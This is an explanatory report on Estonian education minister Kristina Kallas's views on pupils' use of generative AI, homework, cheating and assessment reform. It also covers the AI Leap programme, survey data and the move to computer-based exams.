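# Kristina Kallas on generative AI, homework, cheating and the reform of assessment

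## Kallas, Estonian schools and pupils' use of chatbots

Kristina Kallas (born 1976) is an Estonian political scientist and politician who has been Minister of Education and Research since April 2023. Most older pupils in the school system her ministry oversees already use generative AI, software such as ChatGPT or Gemini that writes text, solves problems or makes images on request. She argues that traditional homework and essays no longer show what a pupil has learned, and that trying to catch AI-assisted cheating is the wrong approach.

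Before taking the post, she worked in universities and party politics. The Estonian Government's biography lists a history degree and a 2016 doctorate in political science from the University of Tartu, and a master's from the Central European University in Hungary. She directed the University of Tartu's Narva College from 2015 to 2019, then became a researcher at Tartu. Much of her other work concerned minorities and language. She sat on the board of the Estonian Refugee Council and advised the OSCE, the European security organisation, on multilingual education in Georgia. She helped found the party Eesti 200 (Estonia 200) and chaired it from 2018 to 2022.

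In *Kristina Kallas* (2026), an interview published on 27 October by Õpetajate Leht, Estonia's newspaper for teachers, Kallas counts only two reforms as her own as minister. They are the switch to Estonian as the language of instruction in all schools and a duty to stay in education until the age of 18, which she treats as including the overhaul of vocational schools. Neither AI nor assessment is on her list. The newspaper said she had nearly half a year left in her term. She was still minister on 11 November 2026, when she was standing in for the prime minister at parliament's question session, according to Daily Baltic's *Kallas, Vahtras and Taro to face MPs' questions* (2026).

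### Who decides what

Estonian schools make most decisions about everyday schoolwork, and the minister does not set homework. Each school writes its own curriculum within the national curriculum, including its grading rules, and teachers choose the tasks. According to the Estonian Government, the minister's formal powers are to steer education policy, run the ministry, appoint the heads of its agencies and decide how it spends its budget.

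Some national rules do govern what happens in the classroom. A recent regulation on the school day is best known for moving the start of lessons to nine o'clock. Kallas complained to Õpetajate Leht that nobody had noticed how much the ministry removed from the same regulation, including the limit on how many tests a class may sit in a week. The ministry has therefore given up control over at least that part of assessment.

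Until December 2025 Estonian schools had no legal basis for using AI applications in formal teaching, according to a case study by Apolitical, an online network for public servants. The obstacle was the law on minors' data, and parliament had to amend the Basic Schools and Upper Secondary Schools Act to remove it, as the Estonian-Canadian newspaper Eesti Elu reported while the change was still in draft. The state therefore decides whether schools may use these tools in lessons, but pupils and their teachers decide how much pupils use the state-backed application and for what.

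That freedom produces uneven results. One participant in the pupil strand of AI Leap, the national AI programme described below, visited five upper secondary schools (grades 10 to 12) between February and April 2026 and interviewed 22 pupils and 11 teachers. The visitor wrote in Õpetajate Leht's *Tehisaru* (2026) that the biggest surprise was the gap between schools, and that in some, people did not know how to create an account or change a password. Thirty-three interviews are too few to measure that gap, but pupils elsewhere also noticed a lack of common rules. AI Leap and two youth organisations held discussions with 950 upper secondary pupils in 18 schools that spring. Õpetajate Leht's *Noored tahavad tehisaru kasutamiseks selgeid kokkuleppeid* (2026) reports that the pupils wanted clear agreements on using AI.

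### The examinations

The state controls the examinations at the end of each stage of schooling much more tightly. Harno, the Education and Youth Board, runs them and is now moving them from paper to computer.

Basic school covers grades 1 to 9 and ends at about age 16. To finish it, pupils sit final examinations in Estonian, mathematics and a subject of their choice. Upper secondary school ends with state examinations in Estonian, mathematics and a foreign language. Eurydice's *Estonia* (2023), a notice from the European Union's information network on education systems, adds that a pupil may replace the foreign language examination with a recognised international test, such as the French DELF.

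Pupils with weak results in the basic school finals can continue their education, but they may have fewer schools to choose from. In 2026, 15,066 pupils took the mathematics paper. The average score rose to 66.39% from 63.87% the year before, but 25.3% of pupils scored below 50%, according to the Harno results in Õpetajate Leht's *Matemaatikaeksami varasemast parem keskmine tulemus varjab lõhe süvenemist* (2026). Some upper secondary schools set their own admission thresholds. Õpetajate Leht's *Õppimiskohustus tõi sajad noored nähtavale* (2026) describes a girl who had hoped to attend upper secondary school and had not applied to any vocational schools. Failing one final reduced her chances, and she still had no school at the start of September. She found a place at a vocational college after her mother called around.

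This matters for the argument about homework because an essay written at home has neither the invigilator nor the national agency that a final examination has. The school decides what the essay is for.

### Pupils moved first

The best evidence on how early pupils took up chatbots comes from Tallinn University. Granström and Oppi (2025), in *Student engagement with AI tools in learning*, analysed answers from 15,631 pupils in grades 6 to 12. Among upper secondary pupils, 90.2% said they used AI tools for learning, compared with 74.2% in grades 6 to 9.

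The university had invited every general education school in the country to take part in its yearly survey. Of roughly 500 eligible schools, 91 completed it, and about three quarters of the pupils in the relevant grades at those schools took part. They filled in an anonymous online questionnaire during a lesson, with a teacher in the room. It first asked whether they used AI tools to support their learning. Those who said yes then picked the tools and purposes from lists or added their own. The paper dates the survey to autumn 2024 in one place and January to February 2024 in another. The earlier date is almost certainly right, because Oppi later placed the survey at the start of 2024.

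ChatGPT was far ahead of every other tool. The most common purposes, in both age groups, were answering homework questions and generating ideas.

The 90% figure comes from schools that volunteered, although their mix of grades, sexes and school types was close to the national one. The question pupils were asked is a bigger limitation, because they could truthfully say yes whether they had tried ChatGPT a few times or used it every evening. "Answering homework questions" also covers both copying out a finished answer and checking one's own, so the figure does not measure cheating.

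Another survey, which Granström and Oppi summarise, gives some indication of pupils' motives. Researchers in the EU Kids Online network questioned 2,481 basic-school pupils in grades 3 to 9, some of them only nine or ten years old, and 66% had used generative AI in the past month. Some 29% reported using it to write essays or stories for school. Among the users, 62% wanted to save time, and about a quarter said they wanted the tool to complete the task for them.

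Teachers were slower to start using AI. Granström and Oppi reported on them separately in *Assessing teachers' readiness and perceived usefulness of AI in education* (2025), using a survey of 3,848 teachers at 133 schools in autumn 2024. Of those who answered the question, 46.8% said they had never used AI applications in their work.

People often compare the 90% of pupils who had used AI with the 47% of teachers who, some ten months later, never had. The comparison is fair as a rough picture, but the pupils were in upper secondary school, while the teachers taught all grades. The teacher paper also reports that 66% of basic school teachers and 50% of upper secondary teachers used AI. Those figures are hard to trust because they are based on 698 basic school teachers and 1,907 upper secondary teachers, while the paper's description of its sample has basic school teachers as by far the largest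 group. The labels may have been swapped, in which case upper secondary teachers' use of AI was closer to their pupils' than the overall comparison suggests.

Oppi, who now heads the AI Leap programme, writes in *Tehisaru ajastul ei tohi ükski õpetaja jääda üksi* (Õpetajate Leht, 2026) that AI arrived in schools before they had discussed what it meant for learning and teaching. A 2026 survey suggests that teachers' use has since caught up. But pupils had been using chatbots for homework for at least two years before the law let schools use them in lessons.

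### What a chatbot can take over

Researchers call the main worry about this cognitive offloading, which means letting a tool do the thinking so that the learner does not practise it. For example, a pupil with ten equations to solve for Friday might photograph the page and copy the chatbot's steps into her exercise book. Her homework would be complete and correct, but she would not have practised deciding what to do at each step, which is why she was set ten equations rather than one.

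Granström and Oppi describe the risk similarly, writing that pupils who no longer have to work out the steps to a solution may miss the chance to form the connections that deeper learning depends on. They present this as a concern from earlier literature and did not test it. Their survey could not have tested it, because it recorded habits and attitudes at a single point in time. Some uses do little harm of this kind, such as having a chatbot format a bibliography.

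What a pupil loses depends on which kind of thinking the task was meant to exercise, and teachers commonly sort these kinds with a scheme named after the American psychologist Benjamin Bloom. It has six levels. A history class on the Treaty of Tartu, the 1920 peace between Estonia and Soviet Russia, could work at any of them:

- **Remembering:** give the year of the treaty.
- **Understanding:** explain in your own words what Soviet Russia recognised by signing it.
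- **Applying:** use the text of the treaty to draw the new border on a blank map.
- **Analysing:** work out what each side gained and what it gave up.
- **Evaluating:** judge whether the Estonian delegation should have held out for more, and defend the judgement.
- **Creating:** write the speech in which a delegate presents the treaty at home.

The last three are called higher-order thinking. A small change can be enough to move a task up the scale. In Research in Estonia's *Start with the teachers* (2025), the education researcher Kairit Tammets suggests asking pupils to give a reason, choose a strategy or come up with a counterargument.

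The levels, however, describe the pupil's thinking, not how difficult a task is for a machine. A chatbot will write the delegate's speech as readily as it will supply the year, so a task high on the scale exercises higher-order thinking only if the pupil does it.

### AI Leap

Estonia responded to pupils' unguided use of chatbots with AI Leap (TI-Hüpe in Estonian), a public-private programme that gives schools AI tools and trains their teachers. President Alar Karis initiated the programme, and the Estonian Ministry of Education and Research announced it on 25 February 2025 in *Estonia Announces A Groundbreaking National Initiative* (2025). The name recalls Tiger Leap, which brought computers and the internet into Estonian schools in the 1990s. Kallas stressed teacher training in the announcement: "Well-prepared teachers will be able to implement AI capabilities smartly in schools." The state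 and private backers each pay half of the €4 million budget for the pilot year.

The original plan was for 20,000 pupils in grades 10 and 11 and 3,000 teachers to start in September 2025. The pilot year ultimately included all 154 upper secondary schools and about 4,900 teachers, according to a later count by Apolitical. Teachers got premium versions of ChatGPT and Gemini from August 2025. Their pupils got access in late January 2026, after the change in the law.

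The pupils received a version of ChatGPT that OpenAI and researchers at the University of Tartu had adapted into a learning application, which steers pupils towards an answer instead of giving it to them. If a pupil requests an essay on the Greek gods, the application first asks what the essay is for and whether the pupil is short of time, whereas standard ChatGPT writes the essay. Estonian educational psychologists drew up 19 criteria for the application's behaviour, including that it should prompt pupils to catch their own mistakes and explain their reasoning. The developers adjust it where it doesn't meet the criteria.

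The application is designed to address offloading, but it can only help pupils who choose it over the tools they already know. By March 2026, 7,700 pupils had activated an account and just under half of those used it in a given week, fewer than one in five of the 20,000 pupils in the pilot. That was only two months after release, so these figures are a poor guide to long-term use. The University of Tartu is running a randomised trial with Stanford University and OpenAI to test whether the application improves learning.

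In September 2026 the programme expanded to vocational schools and basic schools. In basic schools it is mainly training teachers for now, and pupils don't yet have access to the application, called Iti. Some people in the schools think this is too hesitant, according to Õpetajate Leht's *Kutse- ja põhikoolid ootavad TI-hüpet pikisilmi* (2026). Ivo Visak, who runs AI Leap, told the newspaper he was well aware that basic school pupils use AI on a massive scale. For now they use ordinary chatbots, which will write an essay for them if asked.

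## Why Kallas says old homework fails and detection is the wrong answer

Kallas blames AI-written homework mainly on the way teachers set it. She made this case most fully in April 2026 to Michael Bird, a journalist writing for the Romanian education site Școala9. *Poate inteligența artificială să îi facă pe copii mai deștepți?* (Bird, 2026) describes European schools where some pupils use AI for homework and others don't, yet both may get the same marks. Kallas replied that this happens "when the teacher is not in control of the learning process" and has not made AI part of it.

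Kallas says AI is "in everyone's pocket", so teachers have to allow for it when they plan. She says teachers who design a project as they did three years ago will find that some pupils use AI for it and some resist. Bird adds that both groups can get the same marks, and that pupils who avoid the shortcut feel like losers. Neither quite says that a teacher can then learn little from the mark about what a pupil has learned, but the rest of the argument would hardly matter without that conclusion.

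Suppose two pupils hand in essays on *Truth and Justice*, A. H. Tammsaare's long novel of Estonian farm life. One read it over two weekends, and the other spent a few minutes with ChatGPT. Before chatbots, a teacher could take a competent essay as decent evidence that the pupil knew the book. An older sister could have written it, but few pupils had someone with the time and knowledge to do all their homework.

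The marks are unfair to the pupil who did the reading and poor evidence about both pupils. AI Leap could reduce the unfairness by giving everyone the same tools, and in June 2025 RTÉ's *Behind the Story*, an Irish podcast, reported equal access as one of the hopes for the programme. But equal access would not improve the evidence, because the teacher has less reason to believe any of the marks if everyone in the class can produce the essay in a few minutes.

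Kallas wants to change homework rather than end it. By Bird's account, she wants teachers to say which parts of an assignment pupils may do with AI, and to stop setting work that a pupil can hand to a chatbot and present as original. This requires a lot of redesigning, and she told Bird that school principals must find time within the 35-hour working week for teachers to do it together, because teachers won't put their energy into it as an extra.

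### From human evolution to homework

Her early remarks on AI had little to do with schoolwork. Kallas (2023), in her slides for an October talk, *Kas tehnoloogia juhib meid või meie tehnoloogiat?* ("Does technology lead us, or do we lead technology?"), listed three ways of responding to tools such as ChatGPT: ignoring them, making a developmental leap by adapting to them, or making that leap through genetic manipulation. She included growing dependence on AI among the weaknesses.

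In January 2024 Kallas was still talking mostly about evolution, saying in an interview that AI was pushing people to develop higher cognitive skills. Rizvi published the interview as *AI challenges humanity to develop higher cognitive skills, says Estonian minister*. Assessment came up only at the end, where Rizvi paraphrased her as saying that education systems that adopt technology need to change how they assess pupils, as well as how they teach and give feedback. The interview did not mention homework, essays or cheating.

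In May 2024 Kallas told TNGlobal, an Asian technology news site, that schools had to rethink "the design of learning tasks" so that AI became a natural part of them and left more time for demanding thinking. A year later she told RTÉ that pupils left to themselves were using AI to replace their own learning, so schools needed to reconsider what assignments they gave and what they wanted pupils to learn from them. Her 2024 remarks came before the ministry announced AI Leap in February 2025, so she did not come up with the idea of redesigning assignments to defend the programme.

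### The case against detection

Kallas called detection "the wrong fight" in Politico's *Why Estonia is gambling on AI in schools* (2026), a May article that her party reprinted on its website. Her quoted reply begins "That is the wrong fight," and "that" takes its meaning from the reporter's preceding remark that other European countries were cautious about AI and had focused largely on detecting AI-assisted cheating. She was more explicit two years earlier, when she told TNGlobal that prohibiting tools like ChatGPT or investing in programs that detect AI-generated text "is simply a waste of energy, time, and nerves".

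People cannot always tell AI-generated content from human work, according to the Estonian Human Development Report's *Smart use of artificial intelligence requires human intelligence* (2026). Kallas's objection to detection would stand even if they could. She told Politico that the challenge was to put AI into the learning process in a way that strengthens thinking instead of replacing it. With a perfect detector, a teacher would know that the pupil had not written the essay on Tammsaare, but the pupil would still not have read the novel. Daily Baltic's *Teachers say AI makes take-home writing pointless* (2026) reports that one Estonian-language teacher finds AI-written Estonian fairly easy to recognise but has stopped setting written homework anyway.

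A defender of detection could answer that the fear of getting caught makes some pupils do the reading, and that a school has to know whose work it is grading. The second point also applies to Kallas's own teaching. Her university students prepare an outline with AI and then defend it in class, where she can see who "just did five minutes with an AI". She still checks who did the thinking, but by questioning the student instead of inspecting the text.

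Redesigning a task can also change what counts as cheating. Kallas told Bird that if the teacher gives pupils a list of prompts to use at home, they have "no feeling they are cheating".

President Karis has put more weight on honesty. He told Euronews (2025) that Estonia was already dealing with the problem of pupils using AI to write their essays, that teachers and professors should be honest about using AI themselves, and that it was "a matter of trust". Trust could make marks more reliable without any change to the essay, but only if pupils who could easily have AI write it choose not to.

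### What she fears from a ban

Kallas opposes bans because she expects pupils to use AI whatever their school decides. She told Politico that schools risk "significant cognitive decline" if they regulate AI out. A year earlier, she had told RTÉ that without more supervised learning with AI, children would do a lot of unsupervised learning with it, which would harm their skills.

Her view of bans comes partly from experience. She grew up under Soviet rule, and told Politico that the authorities banned so much that people her age spent most of their days working out how to get around the bans. She also argues that pupils can't learn to think critically about AI in a classroom without it.

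Her prediction about homework is surely right, because a school can keep ChatGPT out of lessons but not out of pupils' homes. But her case for using AI in school also assumes that pupils who work with it under a teacher's guidance will use it better on their own. When she lectured in Melbourne in November 2025, someone asked whether she worried that pupils would keep using ordinary ChatGPT instead of the school version. According to Earp in *Teacher exclusive*, a podcast interview for an Australian education magazine, Kallas replied that Estonia couldn't control everything but was afraid to sit and wait. In the interview itself, she said of the experiment, "We don't know how that will come out". Politico reported that about half of the 20,000 pupils were using the school version by May 2026, but that figure doesn't show how many had given up the ordinary one.

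She makes one large exception to her opposition to bans. She told Bird that children in grades 1 to 6 should not use AI, because the early years are for building knowledge. But younger children have phones too, and many basic school pupils already use generative AI. If banning AI for sixteen-year-olds would only lead them to use it out of their teachers' sight, the same could happen with eleven-year-olds. Her position is consistent if she means only that teachers should not bring AI into lessons for younger children. Parents would then decide what those children do at home, and she thinks schools have taken too much responsibility away from parents.

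### Offloading and outsourcing

Kallas expects unguided use of AI to lead to cognitive offloading on a large scale. She told Earp that pupils with AI on their phones might replace their own learning with the machine's, and that this generation might become worse at remembering, understanding, writing and working through complex problems. She presented this as a fear, not a finding, and said it was driving Estonia to act. Some young people have noticed the temptation themselves. Bird cites a 2025 British study in which one in four students agreed that AI made it too easy to find answers without doing the work.

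Kallas contrasts offloading with what she calls cognitive outsourcing, in which the learner hands some mental tasks to AI but still analyses the result. She told Bird that outsourcing is safe as long as people can still analyse what they have outsourced and what comes back. At the Tallinn Digital Summit in October 2025, she said she wanted a generation that uses AI "to expand thinking, not replace it", according to The Baltic Times' *Kallas* (2025).

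Her own speechwriting shows how easily outsourcing turns into offloading. She sometimes gives five or six speeches a week, and she told Earp that she usually outsources the first draft: she describes the audience and the occasion to AI, asks for a draft, usually finds it too general and then decides which points to develop. But she also admitted to using AI for offloading, and one evening she nearly did it again. At ten o'clock, with two university rectors to inaugurate the next day and no speeches written, she asked the school version of ChatGPT to write one as if it were the minister. It declined, saying it was not the minister, and asked her what she wanted to say about Estonian higher education, so she ended up doing the thinking. Kallas already knew the difference between offloading and outsourcing, but it took the application's design to stop her, and a tired sixteen-year-old using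 ordinary ChatGPT would not have been stopped.

The distinction is also less settled than the two terms suggest. *AI and cognitive offloading*, an article from Education International, the global federation of teachers' unions, warns that students may "outsource" too much of the mental work that builds knowledge and skill, which is what Kallas calls offloading. A teacher also can't tell from the terms alone where to draw the line. A pupil may lose very little by having a chatbot summarise a chapter, unless the lesson is about how to summarise.

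### The calculator comparison

Kallas's main evidence that outsourcing can be harmless is the pocket calculator. When calculators arrived, she told Bird, people predicted that nobody would learn the multiplication tables any more. Instead, she says, pupils now finish grade 12 at a higher level than in the 1960s, thanks to calculators. She also thinks Google search made students much better at analysing information quickly. She gave no figures for either claim, and much else about schools has changed since the 1960s.

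The comparison with calculators works when a chatbot does only one part of a task. A pupil who uses a calculator to work out how many tiles will cover an L-shaped floor still has to split the floor into rectangles, decide what to multiply and notice if the answer is implausible. With a chatbot, she can photograph the question and copy out the whole solution, including the explanation. A chatbot can also write a history essay, which a calculator can't do. So the comparison supports outsourcing part of a task while the pupil does the rest, but it is no reason to worry less about the homework that Kallas wants teachers to stop setting.

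Kallas uses the calculator comparison with reservations. Politico reports that she cautions that the value of AI depends on how and when pupils use it. In 2024 she told TNGlobal that the arrival of large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT, could affect humanity as much as the emergence of language did. If she was right about that, the history of the calculator is a poor guide. She also doesn't think calculators made arithmetic optional. In St. Gallen Business Review's *Kristina Kallas on Core Skills, AI and the Failures of European Education*, she says that a 15-year-old who cannot calculate percentages or multiply large numbers lacks basic competence.

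The Google example is more of a problem for her argument. She told Bird that people had feared search engines would stop students memorising, and that this "didn't happen". Later in the interview she said that numeracy, literacy and problem solving in Europe had been "declining for a generation" since digital technology entered schools. She blamed schools for deciding that pupils need not learn facts they could look up, and for taking knowledge out of the curriculum. The two remarks are compatible if, as she generally argues, the effect of a technology depends on how schools respond to it. But in that case schools responded badly to the internet, and the example offers little reassurance about AI.

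### Learning facts and learning to analyse

Kallas wants pupils to learn dates, capitals and history because critical thinking needs something to work on. She told Politico, for example, that pupils must know by heart that the Second World War started in 1939. Suppose a chatbot's answer dates the start of the war to 1941, when Germany invaded the Soviet Union. A pupil who doesn't know the date may copy the answer out, while one who does will ask what happened to the first two years, including the Soviet occupation of Estonia in 1940. But Kallas is not nostalgic for the rote learning of her Soviet school, which she told Earp made pupils memorise and repeat, and punished mistakes. The teacher she remembers best used permitted novels to get the class to question what they read.

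When Kallas explained to Bird what she meant by outsourcing, she gave memorising and analysing as examples of capacities that AI could take over. The example of memorising seems to contradict her insistence on learning facts. Analysing is an even odder example, because it is a higher-order skill in Bloom's scheme and she wants schools to teach more of it.

Age explains part of this. She wants children to build up their knowledge before about 15, and upper secondary pupils to use AI for more demanding work. Older pupils would memorise and understand new material at home "with the help of AI", and analyse, discuss and present it in class. This help need not replace learning, since a pupil who has a chatbot quiz her on the causes of the war still ends up knowing them. It seems fairest to treat her interview remark about outsourcing memorising and analysing as loosely worded, because the rest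 of her proposal does not depend on it.

Kallas's condition for outsourcing is that people can analyse the result. A pupil can judge a chatbot's list of what each side gained from the Treaty of Tartu only if she could have made a rough one herself, and she learns to do that by making a few bad ones. She therefore needs practice at analysis without AI before she can safely outsource it. Age is only a rough guide to when she is ready, because a sixteen-year-old who is good at history may be a beginner in organic chemistry.

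Kallas leaves room for this kind of practice. Politico reports that she wants pupils to keep writing by hand and taking notes, to help them remember. But she tends to present the choice more starkly, telling St. Gallen Business Review that either people develop stronger analytical abilities or they risk declining cognitively while machines improve. Schools can build those abilities partly through work that pupils do without AI, such as supervised writing in class, where a teacher can enforce a ban on AI for the length of the lesson.

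## The assignments and examinations she proposes, and what has changed

Kallas has tried her own advice at the University of Tartu, where she teaches trainee teachers. Politico reports that she redesigned her assignments after realising that students were using AI to do traditional coursework. She told Bird that students now plan a case study with AI, defend the plan in front of the class and then collect evidence, for instance by interviewing teachers and pupils.

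### How the seminar works

Her description is general, so an invented example may help. A student wants to study how a school in Narva is coping with the switch to Estonian as the language of instruction. The student discusses with a chatbot what to focus on and what data she needs, and drafts an outline with it. The teacher can't yet assess much, because a decent outline could come from an hour's argument with the chatbot or from a single prompt, and would look much the same either way. Asking for a copy of the conversation would help a little, but a chatbot can write that too.

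The defence gives the teacher far more evidence of the student's thinking. A classmate might ask why the student plans to interview ten teachers and no pupils, or how she will tell whether lessons are going badly because of the language or a shortage of maths teachers. If she has thought about her outline, she will have an answer, or at least see the problem. Kallas doesn't mind if the ideas came from AI, as long as students "regenerate the thought".

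A student could fake the defence by asking the chatbot for the ten most likely objections and learning the answers. But by the time she can handle follow-up questions, she will know a good deal about her own study, which was the point of the exercise. A bigger problem is that the defence also tests how well people speak. A quick talker may get through an outline she has only just read, while a shy student who spent the weekend on hers freezes.

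Kallas told Bird that arguing in groups and doing research on the ground "cannot be offloaded onto AI". A chatbot can't interview the teacher in Narva, but it can write a transcript, so a student could stay at home and have it invent six plausible interviews. Or the student could do the interviews honestly and then have the chatbot find the themes and write the paper, which would leave much of the analysis to the chatbot. Recordings would make interviews harder to invent, and a second defence, after the fieldwork, would show whether the student had done the analysis. Kallas mentions only the defence of the outline and doesn't say how she marks the finished study.

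The seminar is well designed except for a gap near the end, but it has no published results. Her students are also adults who have chosen to become teachers, whereas schools would have to make it work with teenagers who may not want to be there.

### What she suggests for schools

Kallas wants teachers to specify which parts of an assignment pupils may use AI for. For an essay on *Truth and Justice*, a teacher might allow it for background on how Estonian farmers came to own their land, but not for the argument about why two neighbours spend decades feuding. Teachers can enforce that limit in class but must rely on pupils' honesty at home, so the simplest rule is to allow AI for work done at home and ban it for work done in class. Some Estonian-language teachers already do this by having pupils write under supervision, Daily Baltic reports.

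Kallas suggests that teachers give pupils lists of AI prompts for home study. Her example is physics, where formulas and rules are hard to understand and memorise. The teacher explains them in class, and pupils then work through the prompts at home to confirm what they have learned. With a list on Newton's second law, a pupil might ask the chatbot for a problem about a braking car, try to solve it and then ask the chatbot to look for mistakes. Kallas insists that the teacher write the list, because learning "can go astray" when pupils prompt without guidance.

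A pupil can ask the chatbot for the solution straight away, but she gains little by doing so if she has nothing to hand in. Prompt lists therefore make sense as practice, but if a teacher started marking the chatbot's output, pupils would again have a reason to ask for the solution.

Her larger proposal is that older pupils learn new material at home with AI and spend lessons on analysis, discussion and presentations. This reverses the order of the physics example. Teachers were using this arrangement, often called the flipped classroom, long before chatbots, usually with a video or a textbook chapter as the homework. It helps with assessment because the teacher sees pupils do the demanding part of the work. A familiar weakness is that some pupils will arrive without having done the homework and have little to analyse.

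Some Estonian schools already set chatbot activities as homework to free up class time, according to *Estonia gives high school students free ChatGPT access in pilot program*, a report by the Pakistani broadcaster ARY News. It also describes an English class that recreated the 1816 house party where Mary Shelley came up with *Frankenstein*, with pupils playing the guests in conversation with ChatGPT.

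Bird's interview also includes a biology lesson in which pupils photograph flowers in a park and upload the pictures to ChatGPT for analysis. They spend more time outdoors, but the chatbot may identify the flowers for them. This seems fine if the lesson is about where different plants grow, but rather bad if it is about how to tell them apart.

None of these suggestions is national policy. Kallas told St. Gallen Business Review that politicians should not dictate teaching methods. According to *Lecture notes*, an attendee's account of her Melbourne lecture on an Estonian-Australian website, she warned that prescribing too much turns teachers into clerks. She told Earp that policymakers should give teachers money and training and let them decide whether and how to use AI. Her position is consistent, but it means she can't require teachers to redesign their essay questions.

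The problem she describes also remains unsolved. AI Leap's foundation commissioned an independent analysis from the University of Tartu's ethics centre, which listed the reliability of assessment as one of 12 risks of using AI in education, according to Õpetajate Leht's *Tartu ülikooli eetikakeskuse töörühma analüüs toob esile tehisaru peamised riskid hariduses* (2026).

### No AI before grade 7

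Kallas would keep AI away from pupils until they are about 13. She told Politico that children first need literacy, numeracy and social-emotional skills, as well as factual knowledge. This too is a proposal, and there is no sign that she has made it a rule.

Her plans for grades 7 to 9 are less clear. Her limit would allow those pupils to use AI, but she also wants schools to concentrate on knowledge until about 15 and to turn to higher-order skills, with AI's help, after 16. When St. Gallen Business Review asked about her plans, she gave grades 10 and 11 as her example. She might accept prompt lists in grade 8 but not the full swap between home and class. That would fit her reasoning, though she hasn't said so explicitly.

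In practice, AI Leap is more restrictive than her limit. Its app is still closed to basic school pupils, so a grade 8 teacher who wanted to hand out a prompt list would have to send pupils to an ordinary chatbot.

### What it would cost

Kallas admits that teaching this way is expensive. Discussion and analysis take longer than rote learning, she told Bird, so pupils would need more hours at school. Schools would also need more teachers, because one teacher can't run a discussion with 40 pupils.

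In a class of 24, a seminar in which each pupil has five minutes to defend an outline takes two hours, or nearly three 45-minute lessons. Marking the same pupils' essays took up the teacher's time but no lesson time. Splitting the class in two would halve the seminar time but require a second teacher.

Planning also takes time, and Kallas wants principals to make time for it within the 35-hour week. AI Leap has set up learning circles in which teachers meet weekly or fortnightly to plan how to use AI in their lessons. Õpetajate Leht reports that the circles succeed when the school's management supports them, which supports her point about principals. But longer lessons and more planning have to come out of the same 35 hours, so a school can do both only if it hires people or drops something else.

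Kallas has ideas about which duties teachers could drop. She complained to Bird that schools expect teachers to act as psychologists and to cover everything from financial literacy to cybersecurity, and she wants parents to take back some of the responsibility. She did not say how many extra teachers her approach would need, or who would pay for them. Teachers already complain about their workload, and she told Õpetajate Leht in October 2026 that the reaction to a newly announced study of their working time and duties had surprised her. The study may at least show how many hours could be reassigned to other work.

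### Has any examination changed because of AI?

The claim that Kallas wants oral examinations goes back to a Guardian article from May 2025. Garcia (2025), in *Estonia to provide free AI tools and allow phones in classrooms*, summarised the article as describing an end to essays for homework and an intended shift to oral exams. Garcia does not quote Kallas on oral exams or specify whether she meant national, school or university exams.

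As of early December 2026, no decision to make any national examination oral because of AI has come to light. She might like the idea, since the defence in her seminar is already close to an oral examination. But 15,066 pupils took the basic school mathematics paper in 2026. Examining each of them for fifteen minutes would take nearly 3,800 hours of examiners' time, and all the examiners would have to mark to the same standard.

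There is slightly more evidence of a redesign. According to *Lecture notes*, new national examinations for 2027 would explicitly test analytical, systematic and higher-order thinking alongside subject knowledge, and would help to show whether AI Leap was working. This would be a real change in response to AI, but the evidence for it is one listener's account. *Redefining Education* (2025), the summary by the host, RMIT University, covers her argument for higher-order skills but does not mention examinations.

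The listener may have heard about a more ordinary change. ERR News, the public broadcaster's English service, reported in *Harno* that the basic school examination in Estonian would change substantially in 2027, when it was due to move to computers. That move has since been delayed to 2028. It would be wrong to attribute the exam's new content to AI unless Harno or the ministry confirms the link.

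Other changes to examinations under Kallas had different purposes. In September 2025 her ministry proposed abolishing the remedial examinations at the end of basic school. The Baltic Times' *Estonian education minister* (2025) quotes her as saying that a single failed exam must not push young people out of education. According to ERR News' *Basic school final exams to take place earlier from next year*, the ministry also moved the basic school finals earlier so that upper secondary and vocational schools could use the results for admissions.

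### The research paper

Upper secondary pupils must also complete a research paper or a practical project before they graduate. The requirement dates from a law and national curriculum that came into force in 2010, according to *Uurimistööde ja praktiliste tööde läbiviimise korraldamine gümnaasiumis* (Haridus- ja Teadusministeerium, 2016), the education ministry's guide for schools. The research paper looks more exposed to chatbots than any other work pupils do at this stage, because it is long and they do much of it outside lessons.

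There is no known change to the requirement because of AI, and no known comment on it from Kallas. Schools still prepare pupils for it. Võru Gümnaasium, an upper secondary school in southern Estonia, sets aside 21 lessons of 75 minutes for the subject in 2025/26, according to its course description, *Uurimistöö alused*. Pupils learn to frame a research question or hypothesis and plan a study, with individual supervision. The school's rules also give each paper a reviewer.

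Kallas's silence on the research paper is a little surprising, because it is the closest thing Estonian schools have to her seminar. Supervisors who meet pupils several times can ask why they chose their questions and what went wrong with their questionnaires, and reviewers can press them on their results. A school could adapt the research paper to AI fairly easily by giving those conversations more weight in the mark and the finished text less.

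### E-exams

The biggest change to national examinations is the move from paper to computers, and it had little to do with Kallas's views on AI. Eurydice described the plan, without mentioning AI, in a notice dated 28 March 2023, shortly before she became minister. The expected benefits were more objective assessment, greater efficiency and security, data for learning analytics, and examinations that would be easier to adapt for pupils with special needs.

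The ministry originally planned the switch for 2024. It moved the date to 2026 after technical failures in a pilot, and then to 2027 because it had to build a new system, according to ERR News' *e-exams for basic school leavers delayed to 2027 due to IT glitches*.

Basic school leavers will now sit the first e-exams in spring 2027, in English and in Estonian as a second language. Harno had offered to include Estonian as a first language then too, but the minister decided to wait another year, according to Õpetajate Leht's *E-eksamid on vaid viie kuu kaugusel* (2026). The plan is to hold that exam on computers from spring 2028. The mathematics e-exam is at an earlier stage of development and will follow as soon as possible.

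In autumn 2026 Harno ran two weeks of voluntary trials, for which 17,201 pupils registered in English and 5,271 in Estonian as a second language. The English figure is larger than a normal year group because pupils in grades 7 and 8 could also take part. The trials mainly tested the technology. A computer marked every task, so the papers differed somewhat from the real ones. Harno will hold full rehearsals in February and March, with the same content and organisation as the real examinations.

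One purpose of the autumn trials was to test a locked browser, which stops pupils from opening other pages during the examination. The examination won't start without it. Harno first planned for pupils to open the browser themselves, but restless teenagers clicked too fast and ran into trouble, so schools now have to set it up beforehand, which gives them a little extra work.

E-exams are no better protected against AI than supervised paper examinations were. The locked browser stops pupils from using chatbots on the examination computer, but that risk only arose with the move from paper to computers, and someone still has to watch for phones.

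### AI as a marker

Harno is also considering whether AI could help mark the Estonian examination. Researchers at Tallinn University, led by Merilin Aruvee, found that language models gave grades similar to those of human markers. Aruvee thinks the models are particularly suited to marking a task that tests how well pupils use a source text, ERR News reported.

Nele Toime of Harno told ERR that the agency had no firm view yet and no timetable. It wanted further analysis and, if possible, pilot trials first. She thought AI could be used for longer answers that markers grade against a clear, agreed model, and could produce faster, more consistent results. But she said human markers would always be central.

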